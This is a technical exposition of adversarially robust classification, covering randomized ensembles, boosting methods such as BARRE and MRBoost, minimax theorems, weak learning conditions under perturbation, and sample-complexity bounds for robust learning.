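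Each classifier has robust error 1. Against $f_1$, the adversary moves the negative examples to −1 and the positive examples at −1 to 0, and $f_1$ already misclassifies the positive examples at 1. Suppose the learner instead chooses between the two classifiers by a fair coin toss for each prediction. Moving a negative example to −1 fools only $f_1$, moving it to 1 fools only $f_2$, and no position fools both, so any attack on a negative example fails at least half of the time. A positive example moved to 0 still fools both. The robust error is therefore $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot1=\tfrac34$.

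The adversary needs randomness too. If it always moved the negative examples to 1, the learner could switch to $f_1$ and reduce the error to 1/2. If it instead sends half of them to each side and all the positive examples to 0, both classifiers are wrong three quarters of the time, and neither player can improve.

But the learner could add the two scores. The sum is −1 everywhere, so the combined classifier always predicts $-$. It misclassifies every positive example and no negative ones, even under attack, so its robust error is 1/2. No classifier of any kind can do better, because the adversary can move all the positive examples to 0, where they look exactly like the negative ones.

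| Classifier | Error on negative examples | Error on positive examples | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$f_1$ or $f_2$ alone** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Fair draw** | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| **$+$ if at least one answers $+$** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **$+$ only if both answer $+$** | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last row is the same constant classifier that summing the scores gives. The fair draw therefore helps only a learner who is allowed to use $f_1$ and $f_2$ but not a classifier built from both.

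For a finite set of classifiers, Meunier and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding the best mixture. In each round, the adversary chooses the best attack on the current mixture, and the learner shifts probability away from the classifiers that this attack fools. In boosting the roles are reversed, so the adversary adjusts its weights gradually and the learner responds. With $L$ classifiers, losses of at most 1 and exact attacks, $T$ rounds bring the best mixture found so far within $2\sqrt{L/T}$ of the optimum. For 10 classifiers and a precision of 0.05, this guarantee requires 16,000 rounds. Finding the exact attack is usually NP-hard, so they used an approximate version for neural networks. On CIFAR-10, mixtures of several networks were a little over one percentage point more accurate under attack than one adversarially trained network, but took four to twelve times as long to train.

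### When one classifier is enough

How much a mixture gains depends on whether one perturbation can fool several of its members at once. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, turn this into an exact formula. For each example, take the total weight of the members that some perturbation can fool, and subtract the largest weight that a single perturbation can fool. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they don't. The robust error of the mixture is then

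$$\text{average robust error of the members}-\text{average matching penny gap}.$$

In the example with $f_1$ and $f_2$, the members' average robust error is 1. The gap is 1/2 for the negative examples and zero for the positive ones, so its average is 1/4, and the formula gives 3/4 again. A mixture beats the best available classifier exactly when the average gap is larger than the difference between the members' average robust error and the best classifier's robust error.

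The gap can take any value from zero to one. If the members' boundaries are parallel, a perturbation that crosses the farthest one it can reach also crosses the nearer ones, so the gap is zero and mixing doesn't help. The gap is one for a single example in the plane with one linear classifier for every direction, each with a boundary that just touches the circle of allowed perturbations. An attack can fool each classifier, but only at the point where that classifier's boundary touches the circle. Every classifier therefore has a robust error of 1, while a random draw from all of them has a robust error of 0.

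For problems with two labels, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that some deterministic classifier is always at least as robust as the mixture. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the mixture answers $+$ on input $x$. For any threshold $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the threshold classifier answers $+$ if $h(x)>\alpha$ and $-$ otherwise. If the highest value of $h$ that the adversary can reach from a negative example is 0.3, the adversary fools the mixture with probability 0.3. It fools the threshold classifier only if $\alpha$ is below 0.3, which also has probability 0.3 when $\alpha$ is drawn uniformly at random. The same holds for positive examples. For a finite mixture, the robust error is therefore the average robust error of the threshold classifiers, and at least one of them is no worse than the average. With $f_1$ and $f_2$, thresholds below 1/2 give the third row of the table, with robust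 error 1, and the other thresholds give the fourth row, with robust error 1/2, so the average is 3/4.

The threshold classifiers of a finite mixture are weighted votes, with a constant classifier added to set the threshold. Boosting can produce classifiers of this form, but the learner's set doesn't necessarily contain them. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that mixing gains nothing over the best single classifier if, for any two classifiers in the set, the set also contains the classifier that answers $+$ when at least one of them does and the classifier that answers $+$ only when both do. The set of linear classifiers doesn't have this property, and on one small data set the best linear classifier has a robust error of 1/3 while a mixture of two has 1/4.

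A learner who may use any function has the property automatically. Pydi and Jog proved in 2021 that for two labels and data with a probability density, the order of moves then makes no difference, even if the learner plays a single classifier. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, extended this to general distributions and to many of the smoother losses that people use in training because the error rate itself is too hard to minimize. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) uses their theorem to derive the same result for the error rate.

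Frank and Niles-Weed also show that an optimal attack in this game is a best response to every optimal classifier. They suggest this explains why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Pinot and colleagues conclude instead that an attack meant for all classifiers is never the best one against any of them, because their adversary is penalized for moving points. In the example with two normal distributions, shifting everything by 0.5 is an optimal attack that doesn't require knowing the classifier, but it moves points more than necessary, so a penalized adversary wouldn't choose it.

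With three labels, a single classifier may not be enough even if every function is allowed. Suppose three equally common examples with different labels lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2, and the adversary can move each by up to 1. It can move any two examples to the midpoint between them, but it can't bring all three together. A deterministic classifier gives each midpoint only one label, so at least one of the two examples that can be moved there is vulnerable. At most one of the three examples is therefore safe, and the robust error is at least 2/3. A classifier that tosses a coin between the two labels at each midpoint has a robust error of 1/2. This can't happen with two labels, because at least two of any three examples share a label and don't conflict. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass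 Adversarial Classification*, use graph theory to study such conflicts. They identify three structural conditions on the data that are necessary for randomizing to help, and construct several distributions where it lowers the optimal robust error significantly.

These theorems apply to neural networks only indirectly, since a network of a given size can't represent every function. A mixture of networks could be better than any single network of that size, even with two labels.

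### Turning a random draw into a vote

Boosting replaces a random draw with a majority vote. This also works against a perturbing adversary if the correct label has more than half of the weight at every point of every perturbation set. The individual classifiers don't have to be robust. Suppose an image has three harmful perturbations and each of three classifiers misclassifies a different one. Each classifier has a robust error of 1 on this image, a random draw has 1/3, and the majority vote has 0. This is the same three-by-three mistake matrix as before, with perturbations of one image in place of examples.

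A low average error doesn't guarantee the condition. If three classifiers each get two out of three examples wrong, and every example receives two wrong votes, a random draw is wrong two thirds of the time and the vote is always wrong. Still, the vote's robust error can't be more than twice the random draw's, because the vote fails on an example only if some perturbation makes classifiers with at least half the total weight wrong, and the random draw then fails with probability at least 1/2. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' theorem shows that when a majority vote does worse than the draw on a problem with two labels, a different voting threshold does at least as well as the draw.

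As in Nisan's proof about circuits, the vote needs only a modest random sample of a large mixture. If the wrong labels have at most $1/2-\gamma$ of the weight at each of $N$ perturbed inputs, some sample of slightly more than $\ln(N)/(2\gamma^2)$ members is right on all of them. AdaBoost needs the same number for $N$ examples. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) applies a similar idea to classifiers that add random noise to their input. It fixes a set of noise samples in advance and combines the resulting answers into a deterministic classifier. The number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of options the adversary has.

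One reason to prefer a deterministic classifier is that an attacker may try again. Robust error measures the average result of a single attempt. If each draw fails on a perturbed input with probability 1/4, an attacker who submits that input ten times gets at least one mistake with probability 94%. A vote gives the same answer all ten times. However, a random draw needs less computation, because it runs only one network per prediction while a vote runs all of them.

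### Boosted Adversarial Training

Pinot and colleagues turned their second theorem into a training method, Boosted Adversarial Training. It trains a first network $h_1$ by ordinary adversarial training, creates adversarial examples against it, and trains a second network $h_2$ on these examples without any further attack. For each prediction, it draws one of the two networks at random, with $h_1$ drawn 80% of the time in the main experiments. As in boosting, the second network learns from inputs chosen to make the first one fail, but there is only one such step, and each prediction comes from one randomly drawn network instead of a vote.

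On CIFAR-10, the mixture had an accuracy of 0.55 under a PGD attack adapted to random classifiers, compared with 0.42 for the adversarially trained network alone. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.40 and 0.26. The mixture was slightly less accurate on clean images, with 0.80 on CIFAR-10 compared with 0.83 for the network alone.

The gain disappeared under a stronger attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that the adapted PGD attack can miss harmful perturbations of a random mixture, and they developed an attack that finds more of them. They trained mixtures by the same method and tested them with both attacks. With ResNet-18, a common image network, the mixture's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.6% under the earlier attack and 47.4% under the new one, while the adversarially trained network alone had 51.7%. The mixture also did worse than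 the single network with four other network designs and on three other data sets. In a closer test of one mixture, the best probability for using $h_2$ was zero.

Simple arithmetic casts doubt on the original result. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) point out in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* that $h_2$ is not robust, so an attack can fool it on practically every image. The first network, $h_1$, had an accuracy of 0.42 under attack, so it can be fooled on at least 58% of images. If the mixture uses $h_1$ 80% of the time, its error is at least 0.8 on those images and at least 0.2 on the rest, or 0.548 on average. Its true accuracy under attack is therefore at most about 0.45, regardless of the accuracy measured with the adapted PGD attack.

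The same paper solves the case of two classifiers completely. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be their robust errors, and let $p$ be the share of examples on which an attack can fool either classifier but no single perturbation fools both. On these examples, the adversary attacks whichever classifier the learner uses more often, so the loss is lowest when both are equally likely. On all other examples, the loss changes in a straight line as the learner shifts probability from one classifier to the other. The best choice is therefore either a fair coin or one of the classifiers alone. The fair coin wins if $p>|\eta_1-\eta_2|$, and its robust error is

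$$\frac{\eta_1+\eta_2-p}{2}.$$

For $f_1$ and $f_2$, with $\eta_1=\eta_2=1$ and $p=1/2$, this again gives 3/4. It also means that an uneven draw, such as 80% and 20%, is never the only optimal choice. The fair coin's error is at least half of the larger robust error, so pairing a good network with one that has no robustness can't bring the error below 1/2 unless the good network already achieves that alone.

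### Training the members against the whole mixture

Dbouk and Shanbhag used these results to design a boosting method called BARRE. The first network comes from ordinary adversarial training. Each later network starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on perturbations chosen to fool the whole current mixture, including the new network. Including the new network keeps it from becoming easy to attack, which was the flaw in Boosted Adversarial Training. BARRE also recomputes the probabilities for drawing the networks at regular intervals. For two or three networks, it only has to check a short list of candidates, and for more it uses a gradual update similar to the one by Meunier and colleagues.

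The experiments used the stronger attack. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18, with four networks in each combination. MRBoost is a boosting method by Zhang and colleagues that adds up the networks' scores instead of drawing one network at random.

| Method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Networks run per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One adversarially trained network** | 80.96% | 48.72% | 1 |
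| **Random draw, networks trained independently** | 80.99% | 51.43% | 1 |
| **Random draw, MRBoost networks** | 83.13% | 51.82% | 1 |
| **Random draw, BARRE networks** | 83.54% | 52.13% | 1 |
| **MRBoost with added scores** | 85.07% | 52.15% | 4 |

BARRE gains 3.4 points over a single network and almost matches MRBoost with a quarter of the computation per prediction. Training four networks independently and drawing one at random already gains 2.7 points, so training against the mixture adds only 0.7. The boosted networks have a clearer advantage on clean images. With five members and a smaller network, ResNet-20, BARRE raised accuracy under attack from 41.99% to 47.35%, while independent training reached 45.77%.

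The MRBoost rows compare drawing one network at random with adding the networks' scores, which is deterministic. Adding the scores is only 0.3 points better under attack but almost two points better on clean images. Dbouk and Shanbhag also note that a larger single network can match MRBoost's accuracy under attack with about the same computation, so the main reason to use several networks is that drawing one at random takes little computation.

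In theory, mixtures could do far better than this. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that if the members have robust errors $\eta_1\le\dots\le\eta_M$, the mixture's robust error is at least the smallest $\eta_k/k$, and that this bound cannot be raised using these errors alone. For four networks with robust errors of about 0.51 each, the bound is 0.13, compared with the 0.48 that BARRE achieved. The mixture could reach the bound only if no perturbation fooled two networks at once, but in practice a perturbation that fools one often fools the others.

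More recent measurements suggest that even an undefended network can be useful in a mixture if the attacker is more limited. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the attacker and the defender each choose between an undefended model and a defended one. At the mixed equilibrium on ImageNet, the defender uses the undefended model 21.53% of the time, the attacker targets it 5.28% of the time, and the attack reduces accuracy by 36.07%. This doesn't show that Boosted Adversarial Training is robust, because the attacker here has only two options, whereas robust error allows any perturbation within the limit, including one designed to fool both models at once.

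## What a weak learner must do for the vote to withstand perturbation

A vote withstands a perturbing adversary if the right label gets the most votes at every point of every perturbation set. In ordinary boosting, some vote classifies every training example correctly whenever a weak learner beats chance on every weighting of those examples. Extending this result to perturbed inputs requires deciding whether the adversary chooses the perturbations before or after seeing the weak learner's classifier.

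Take two labels, and suppose that the adversary picks the example weights $p_i$, the learner answers with a classifier $h$, and the adversary then perturbs each input to fool $h$. The classifier gets credit for an example only if it is right on the whole perturbation set. For every weighting $p$, the learner therefore needs a classifier with

$$\sum_i p_i\max_{x'\in U(x_i)}\mathbf 1\{h(x')\neq y_i\}\;\le\;\frac12-\gamma.$$

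Call this the all-or-nothing condition. Now suppose that the adversary has to fix the perturbations together with the weights. It commits to a distribution $P$ over pairs of an example and a perturbation, and for every such $P$ the learner needs a classifier with

$$\Pr_{(i,x')\sim P}\big[h(x')\neq y_i\big]\;\le\;\frac12-\gamma.$$

We call this the committed-adversary condition. Zhang and colleagues based MRBoost on it, while Abernethy and colleagues based their boosting method on the all-or-nothing condition.

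### Credit only for complete robustness

Both methods allow more than two labels, where even ordinary boosting needs a more careful definition of a weak learner. *A Theory of Multiclass Boosting* (Mukherjee and Schapire, 2011) works out that definition. It is not enough for the learner to beat random guessing, as the learner that can rule out only one of two wrong labels showed. But requiring accuracy above 1/2 is stricter than necessary, because simple classifiers such as decision stumps often fall short of it although their vote can be very accurate. Suppose five classifiers vote on five examples, with four possible labels. Each classifier is right on two examples, and each example gets two votes for the right label and one for each of the three wrong labels. The vote is then right on every example, although each classifier has an accuracy of only 2/5 when the examples are weighted equally.

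The right condition puts weights on pairs of an example and a wrong label. Under every weighting, some classifier must give the correct label more often than the paired wrong label, by at least a fixed amount. In the five-example case, two of the five classifiers give the correct label for any pair and one gives the paired wrong label. Averaged over the five classifiers, the difference is 1/5, so some classifier always achieves at least that. Mukherjee and Schapire proved that this condition holds exactly when some vote is correct on every training example. An earlier algorithm, AdaBoost.MR, already used the condition implicitly.

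Abernethy and colleagues adapt it to perturbed inputs with the robust loss

$$\ell(h;x,y,y')=\mathbf 1\{\exists x'\in U(x):h(x')=y'\}-\mathbf 1\{\forall x'\in U(x):h(x')=y\}.$$

The loss is −1 if $h$ outputs the correct label $y$ on the whole perturbation set, 1 if it outputs $y'$ for some perturbation, and 0 if it makes errors on the set but never outputs $y'$. For every weighting of the pairs, a robust weak learner returns a classifier with expected loss at most $-2\gamma$. With two labels, this is the all-or-nothing condition above.

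Having more labels makes the condition easier to meet. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 45.8% of images under attack, less than half. Suppose a network does equally well on its training images, and an attack can make it assign any of seven of the nine wrong labels to each vulnerable image. With equal weights on all pairs, the expected loss is $0.542\cdot\tfrac79-0.458\approx-0.04$. This is negative, so the network meets the condition. If the attack can produce eight of the wrong labels, the loss is positive and the network doesn't meet it.

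Their theorem is that if a robust weak learner exists, some weighting of its classifiers gives a vote that is right on every allowed perturbation of every training example. The proof turns the problem into ordinary multiclass boosting. For each classifier $h$, define a new predictor $\tilde h$ that answers each training input with a set of labels:

- The set contains the right label if $h$ gives the right label on the whole perturbation set.
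- The set contains a wrong label if some perturbation makes $h$ answer it.

If $h$ sees a picture of a cat, and perturbations can make it answer "dog" but never "fox", then $\tilde h$ answers {dog}. The ordinary loss of $\tilde h$, which is 1 if its set contains $y'$ minus 1 if it contains $y$, equals the robust loss of $h$. The new predictors therefore satisfy the ordinary weak learning condition, and the usual minimax argument gives weights for which

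$$\text{weight of }\{h \text{ right on all of } U(x)\}\;>\;\text{weight of }\{h \text{ that some perturbation turns to } y'\}$$

for every example and every wrong label $y'$. Now fix one perturbed input $x'$. All the classifiers on the left answer $y$ there, and every classifier that answers $y'$ there is among those on the right. So $y$ gets more votes than $y'$ at $x'$, and the vote is right.

Testing this condition can be slow because it requires searching for a perturbation toward each wrong label, or 999 searches per image for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Abernethy and colleagues therefore also give a stricter condition, which requires robust error of at most $1/2-\gamma$ on every weighting, whatever the number of labels. Testing it requires only one search per image, for a perturbation that causes any mistake. The stricter condition also guarantees more, since the right label then gets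 at least $1/2+\gamma$ of the votes at every perturbation.

Even one exact search is NP-hard in general, but an approximate search can be enough. Suppose the search always finds a harmful perturbation within distance $\varepsilon$ if there is one within $\varepsilon/c$. If the set of classifiers satisfies the stricter condition at distance $\varepsilon$, boosting with this search gives a vote that is robust to perturbations up to distance $\varepsilon/c$.

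Some classifiers have a guaranteed radius around each input, within which their answer cannot change. Abernethy and colleagues show how to compute such a radius for the vote. They order the members by radius and assume that, in the worst case, those with the smallest radii all switch to the strongest rival label. If five equally weighted members agree on an input and have radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the vote is safe up to 0.3, because only two members can change their answer within that distance.

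### Beating chance on a committed attack

With more than two labels, Zhang and colleagues' adversary commits to a distribution $P$ over triples of an example, a wrong label $y'$ and a perturbed input $x'$. For every such $P$, the learner needs a classifier with

$$\Pr_P[h(x')=y]-\Pr_P[h(x')=y']\;\ge\;2\gamma.$$

They prove that this is a necessary and sufficient condition for every vote with the largest minimum robust margin to have no robust training error. The proof is the original minimax argument, applied to a table with a column for each triple. If the minimax theorem holds for this table,

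$$\min_P\max_h\Big(\Pr_P[h(x')=y]-\Pr_P[h(x')=y']\Big)=\max_Q\min_{(x,y),\,y',\,x'}\Big(\Pr_{h\sim Q}[h(x')=y]-\Pr_{h\sim Q}[h(x')=y']\Big),$$

where $Q$ is a weighting of the classifiers. The right side is the largest minimum robust margin, and a vote is right on every perturbation exactly when this margin is positive. The condition makes the left side at least $2\gamma$, so the two sides are positive together.

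No boosting method can therefore guarantee a robust vote under a weaker condition, because any condition that guarantees one also guarantees a positive robust margin, which implies the committed-adversary condition. This limit applies only to methods that output a weighted vote of the given classifiers. In the earlier example of three points on a line, with labels $+$, $-$ and $+$, suppose the learner has only the left rule and the right rule. With weight 1/2 on each positive example, both rules have error 1/2, so the condition fails and no weighted vote of the two is correct on all three points. But a classifier that predicts $+$ whenever at least one of the rules does is correct on all three.

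The other limitation is that the minimax theorem can fail when a perturbation set contains infinitely many inputs. Hanneke, Livni and Moran (2021), in *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax*, describe a game where it fails, in which two players each pick a whole number and the larger number wins. Whoever commits first almost always loses, even with a mixed strategy, because the opponent can name a number that the mixture almost never exceeds. The table of this game is triangular, with wins on one side of the diagonal and losses on the other. The paper proves that the minimax theorem holds for every game of wins and losses whose table does not contain arbitrarily large triangles of this kind.

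Perturbations can produce such triangles. Suppose an example with label $+$ has the perturbation set $[0, 1]$, and for each $t$ in $(0, 1]$ the learner has a classifier that is wrong on $(0, t)$ and right elsewhere. For any distribution the adversary commits to, the probability of $(0, t)$ shrinks to zero with $t$, so some classifier has an error below 1% and the committed-adversary condition holds. But if the learner commits to a vote, the adversary can choose a positive input so close to 0 that nearly all the members are wrong, so no vote is robust.

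Zhang and colleagues assume that the sets of classifiers and perturbations are compact and apply Sion's minimax theorem. The theorem also requires a form of continuity, which a loss that jumps from 0 to 1 may not have. Compactness alone doesn't exclude the example, because adding an always-wrong classifier for $t=0$ makes the range of $t$ compact, and still no vote is robust. This problem doesn't arise for digital images, because pixels have finitely many values and von Neumann's theorem applies.

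### Robust voters and robust votes

The all-or-nothing condition implies the committed-adversary condition. Suppose the adversary commits to a distribution $P$ over triples, and a robust weak learner is given only the weights of the pairs $(x,y')$. It returns a classifier whose probability of being right on the entire perturbation set exceeds by at least $2\gamma$ the probability that some perturbation can make it answer $y'$. On the perturbations in $P$, the classifier is right at least as often as it is right on the entire set, and it answers $y'$ at most as often as some perturbation can make it answer $y'$, so the difference is still at least $2\gamma$.

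The converse is false. In the earlier example of one image with three perturbations and three classifiers, each classifier is wrong on a different perturbation. An adversary that moves last can therefore always fool any single classifier, so each has a robust error of 1 and the all-or-nothing condition fails.

If the adversary must commit first, this is the same three-by-three boosting game with perturbations in place of examples. Its value is 1/3, so the committed-adversary condition holds with an edge of 1/6, and the equally weighted vote classifies all three perturbations correctly with a robust margin of 1/3.

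With $N$ perturbations and $N$ classifiers of this kind, every classifier still has a robust error of 1, but some classifier has an error of at most $1/N$ against a committed adversary. Zhang and colleagues use a continuous version, in which the adversary can move a single input at 0 anywhere between −1 and 1. Each classifier is wrong on an interval of length 0.1, and there is a classifier for every position of the interval. Twenty such intervals cover the whole range and overlap only at their endpoints, so under any distribution over perturbations, at least one interval has a probability of at most 1/10. The classifier that is wrong on that interval therefore has an error of at most 1/10, although every classifier has a robust error of 1.

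With two labels, the all-or-nothing condition holds exactly when the classifiers can be weighted so that, for every example, most of the voting weight belongs to classifiers that are right on all of its perturbations. The committed-adversary condition requires only that, at each perturbed input, most of the weight belongs to classifiers that are right on that input, and these classifiers may differ from one input to another.

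The distinction matters if the learner draws one classifier at random and the attacker finds out which one. Under the all-or-nothing condition, the learner can choose the weights so that the attack fails more than half the time on every training example. In the three-perturbation case, the attack always succeeds.

### The MRBoost algorithm

MRBoost finds the vote by repeated play. The adversary uses the multiplicative update from ordinary boosting on triples instead of examples. Let the loss of a classifier on a triple be 1 if it answers $y'$ at $x'$, −1 if it gives the right label $y$, and 0 if it gives any other label. The algorithm has a step size $\eta$ and runs as follows:

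1. Start with the uniform distribution $P_1$ over all triples.
2. In round $t$, find the classifier $h_t$ with the lowest expected loss under $P_t$.
3. Make the new probability of each triple proportional to $\exp\big(\eta\sum_{j\le t}\text{loss of }h_j\big)$ and go to the next round.
4. After $T$ rounds, output the vote in which $h_1,\dots,h_T$ count equally.

The adversary thus puts more weight on perturbations that fooled many earlier classifiers, but keeps some weight on the others. Its distribution $P_t$ maximizes the total expected loss of the earlier classifiers minus $1/\eta$ times the relative entropy between $P_t$ and the uniform distribution. Without the entropy term, the adversary would put all its weight on the perturbations that fool the current vote most. If the only allowed perturbation is to leave the input unchanged, MRBoost becomes AdaBoost for two labels and AdaBoost.MR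 for more, except that it chooses the step size differently.

For $n$ examples, $K$ labels and $\eta\le 1/(2\sqrt T)$, Zhang and colleagues state that the minimum robust margin after $T$ rounds is within

$$\xi(T)=\frac{3\,\big|\ln\big(nK\,\mathrm{Vol}(U)\big)\big|}{\sqrt T}$$

of the best possible one, where $\mathrm{Vol}(U)$ is the volume of a perturbation set. The dimension $d$ of the input enters through this volume. An $\ell_\infty$ ball has volume $(2\varepsilon)^d$, and the logarithm turns the power into a factor, so the rate is of order $d\ln(nK/\varepsilon)/\sqrt T$. Since $T$ appears under a square root, twice the dimension takes about four times as many rounds.

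This bound is very large for images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 colour values each, and a common perturbation limit is 8/255. If the best robust margin is 0.2, which corresponds to an edge of 0.1, $\xi(T)$ falls below it only after about 16 billion rounds.

### The cost of a distribution over perturbations

The stated rate also needs an assumption that the proof doesn't make. The proof requires only that the losses be bounded and measurable, but the algorithm can then miss a harmful perturbation forever. Suppose the learner has three classifiers for a single example whose perturbation set is an interval. The first is wrong at one point, and the other two are each wrong on a short interval elsewhere. An equal vote of the three has a robust margin of 1/3. But a single point has probability zero under the uniform distribution, so the first classifier has zero expected error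 and MRBoost selects it. The update leaves the distribution uniform, so MRBoost selects the same classifier in every round, and the final vote has a robust margin of −1 however large $T$ is.

The same difficulty arises when choosing algorithm settings from past data. *Data-driven Algorithm Design* (2020) explains that if losses can jump sharply, an opponent can prevent any method from achieving no regret on a continuous set. In each round, the opponent takes an interval of points that have had no losses so far and assigns a loss to every point in either its left or right half, chosen at random. The player incurs a loss half the time, while some point in the remaining interval has never incurred one.

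The average regret per round does go to zero if the jumps are spread out. Suppose that the losses are constant between jumps, that the set lies in a ball of radius $R$, and that at most $k$ of the $T$ losses jump within distance $w$ of the best point. Over all $T$ rounds, the exponential update then has a total regret of order

$$\sqrt{T\,d\,\ln(R/w)}+k.$$

For MRBoost, this means that the perturbations close to the worst one must fool almost the same classifiers. The number of rounds depends on the dimension because the update has to find the ball of radius $w$ around the best point, which makes up only about $(w/R)^d$ of the volume. If $k$ is small, the number of rounds now grows in proportion to $d$ instead of $d^2$.

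Digital images need no such assumption, because their perturbation sets are finite. If each of the 3,072 colour values can change by at most 8 steps in either direction, an image has up to $17^{3072}$ perturbations. Freund and Schapire's formula depends on the number of columns only through its logarithm, which here is about 8,717. With an edge of 0.1, the adversary's update gives a robust vote after about 3.5 million rounds. Under the all-or-nothing condition, the adversary needs weights only for the 450,000 pairs of an image and a wrong label, and 5,207 rounds are enough for the same edge. However, a learner with an edge of 0.1 under the committed-adversary condition may have no edge under the all-or-nothing condition.

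No computer can store a weight for each of $17^{3072}$ perturbations, and drawing samples from the distribution also takes a lot of computation. For neural networks, Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the distribution with a single perturbation per image, the worst one that a gradient search finds.

This shortcut loses the guarantee, as the example with three perturbations shows. Suppose the adversary always plays the perturbation that fools the most earlier classifiers, the learner always answers with a classifier that is right on it, and both choose the lowest number in a tie. The learner starts with classifier 1. The adversary plays perturbation 1, and the learner answers with classifier 2. The next round repeats these moves, which puts classifier 2 ahead. The adversary then plays perturbation 2, and the learner goes back to classifier 1. The learner keeps switching between classifiers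 1 and 2 and never uses classifier 3, so the vote is always wrong or tied on at least one perturbation. A distribution with some weight on both perturbations would have led the learner to classifier 3, the only one that is right on both. Zhang and colleagues' practical version attacks the network being trained together with the earlier ones, which they found makes training more stable.

### Learners that are robust on less than half of the data

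Another way to avoid a distribution over perturbations is to train only on unperturbed examples and require robustness on a small share of them. *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (Blum, Montasser and colleagues, 2022) studies learners that make few mistakes on unperturbed inputs but are robust on only a share $\beta$ of them, such as 10%. It assumes that the true label never changes within a perturbation set. If $\beta$ is above 1/2 on every distribution, the learner meets the all-or-nothing condition and ordinary boosting works. At exactly 1/2, boosting can fail. Blum and colleagues construct a learning problem where some learner is right on every unperturbed input and robust on half of them, but no algorithm can reliably achieve a robust error below 1/2.

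A small $\beta$ is sufficient if the classifier is robust over a set larger than the perturbation set, meaning that its answer stays the same on all inputs that share a possible perturbation with $x$. If the perturbation set is a ball of radius $\varepsilon$, the larger set is the ball of radius $2\varepsilon$.

Robustness at the doubled radius lets a classifier confirm, from the perturbed input alone, that the perturbation hasn't changed its label. Given a possibly perturbed input $z$, the classifier checks every original input that $z$ could have come from. If it would give them all the same label, it outputs that label, and otherwise it abstains. The original $x$ is one of the inputs it checks, so an attacker can make it abstain but can't make it output a label different from the one it gives $x$. Every input it checks lies within $2\varepsilon$ of $x$, so if it is robust at $x$ at the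 doubled radius, it never abstains on a perturbation of $x$.

Blum and colleagues' algorithm trains the first classifier on the original distribution and each later one only on examples where every earlier classifier abstains on some perturbation. Each round removes at least a share $\beta$ of the remaining examples, so with $\beta=0.1$ less than a third remain after eleven rounds. The classifiers form a cascade instead of a vote, and the first one that doesn't abstain gives the answer. Once the cascade's robust error is at most 1/3, ordinary boosting can use the whole procedure as a weak learner and reduce the error further.

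This method cannot handle the example with three perturbations, because none of the classifiers in that example is robust even on the original perturbation set. But requiring robustness at a doubled radius is no stronger than necessary, because Blum and colleagues prove that any algorithm that learns a concept with robust error $\epsilon$ below 1/4 can be turned into one that is robust at the doubled radius on a share $(1-\epsilon)/2$ of the data, with an ordinary error of at most $2\epsilon$.

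## Turning ordinary learners into robust ones

A weak learner that meets the conditions above yields a vote with no robust errors on the training set. A guarantee for new inputs also requires knowing how many training examples are enough. Learning theorists have proved several such guarantees by boosting. Each proof assumes an oracle, a subroutine that always solves some simpler learning problem, and the results differ mainly in how much the oracle has to do.

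### A short list of perturbations

*Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs* (Feige, Mansour and Schapire, 2015) studies an adversary that can replace each input with one of at most $k$ others. These don't have to be close to the original, so they could be $k$ rewordings of a spam message. Every example keeps its weight, and the learner may use a randomized classifier. The oracle performs empirical risk minimization, which means it takes weighted, labeled inputs and returns the classifier in a fixed class with the lowest weighted error.

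As in boosting, the adversary uses multiplicative weights, and the oracle returns the best classifier for each weighting. But the adversary rescales the weights separately for each example, so weight moves only between perturbations of the same example. After $T$ rounds, the learner draws one of the $T$ classifiers at random for each prediction.

Their theorem, as restated in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2018), requires $4n\ln(k)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to bring both players within $\varepsilon$ of the value of the game on $n$ examples. The factor $n$ seems unnecessary. The adversary runs a separate update for each example, with a regret per round of at most $2\sqrt{\ln(k)/T}$, so the average over the examples has the same bound. Therefore $4\ln(k)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are enough for any number of examples. For $k=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$,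 this is 3,685 rounds. The method also works if no classifier in the class is perfectly robust, because the game still has a value.

To carry the result over to new inputs, Feige and colleagues need a number of training examples of order $\ln(|H|/\delta)/\varepsilon^4$, where $|H|$ is the number of classifiers in the class and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. This bound is infinite for a class like the linear classifiers. Attias and colleagues replace it with one of order

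$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(d\,k\ln k+\ln\frac1\delta\Big),$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. Take the rules on a line that answer $+$ above some threshold and $-$ below it. They can give a single input either label, but they can never label the left one of two inputs $+$ and the right one $-$, so their VC dimension is 1. For linear classifiers in the plane it is 3. Without an adversary, a class is learnable to any accuracy exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the number of examples needed grows in proportion to it.

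The factor $k\ln k$ appears because an example counts as a robust error if any of its $k$ perturbations causes a mistake. A classifier's pattern of robust errors therefore combines $k$ patterns of ordinary errors, which can raise the VC dimension by a factor of that order. Whether the newer bound is better depends on $k$. For a class of one million classifiers with $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$, and ignoring constants, the older bound is 2.7 million examples. The VC dimension of this class is at most 19, so the newer bound is at most 176,000 examples if $k=10$, but up to 52 million if $k=1{,}000$.

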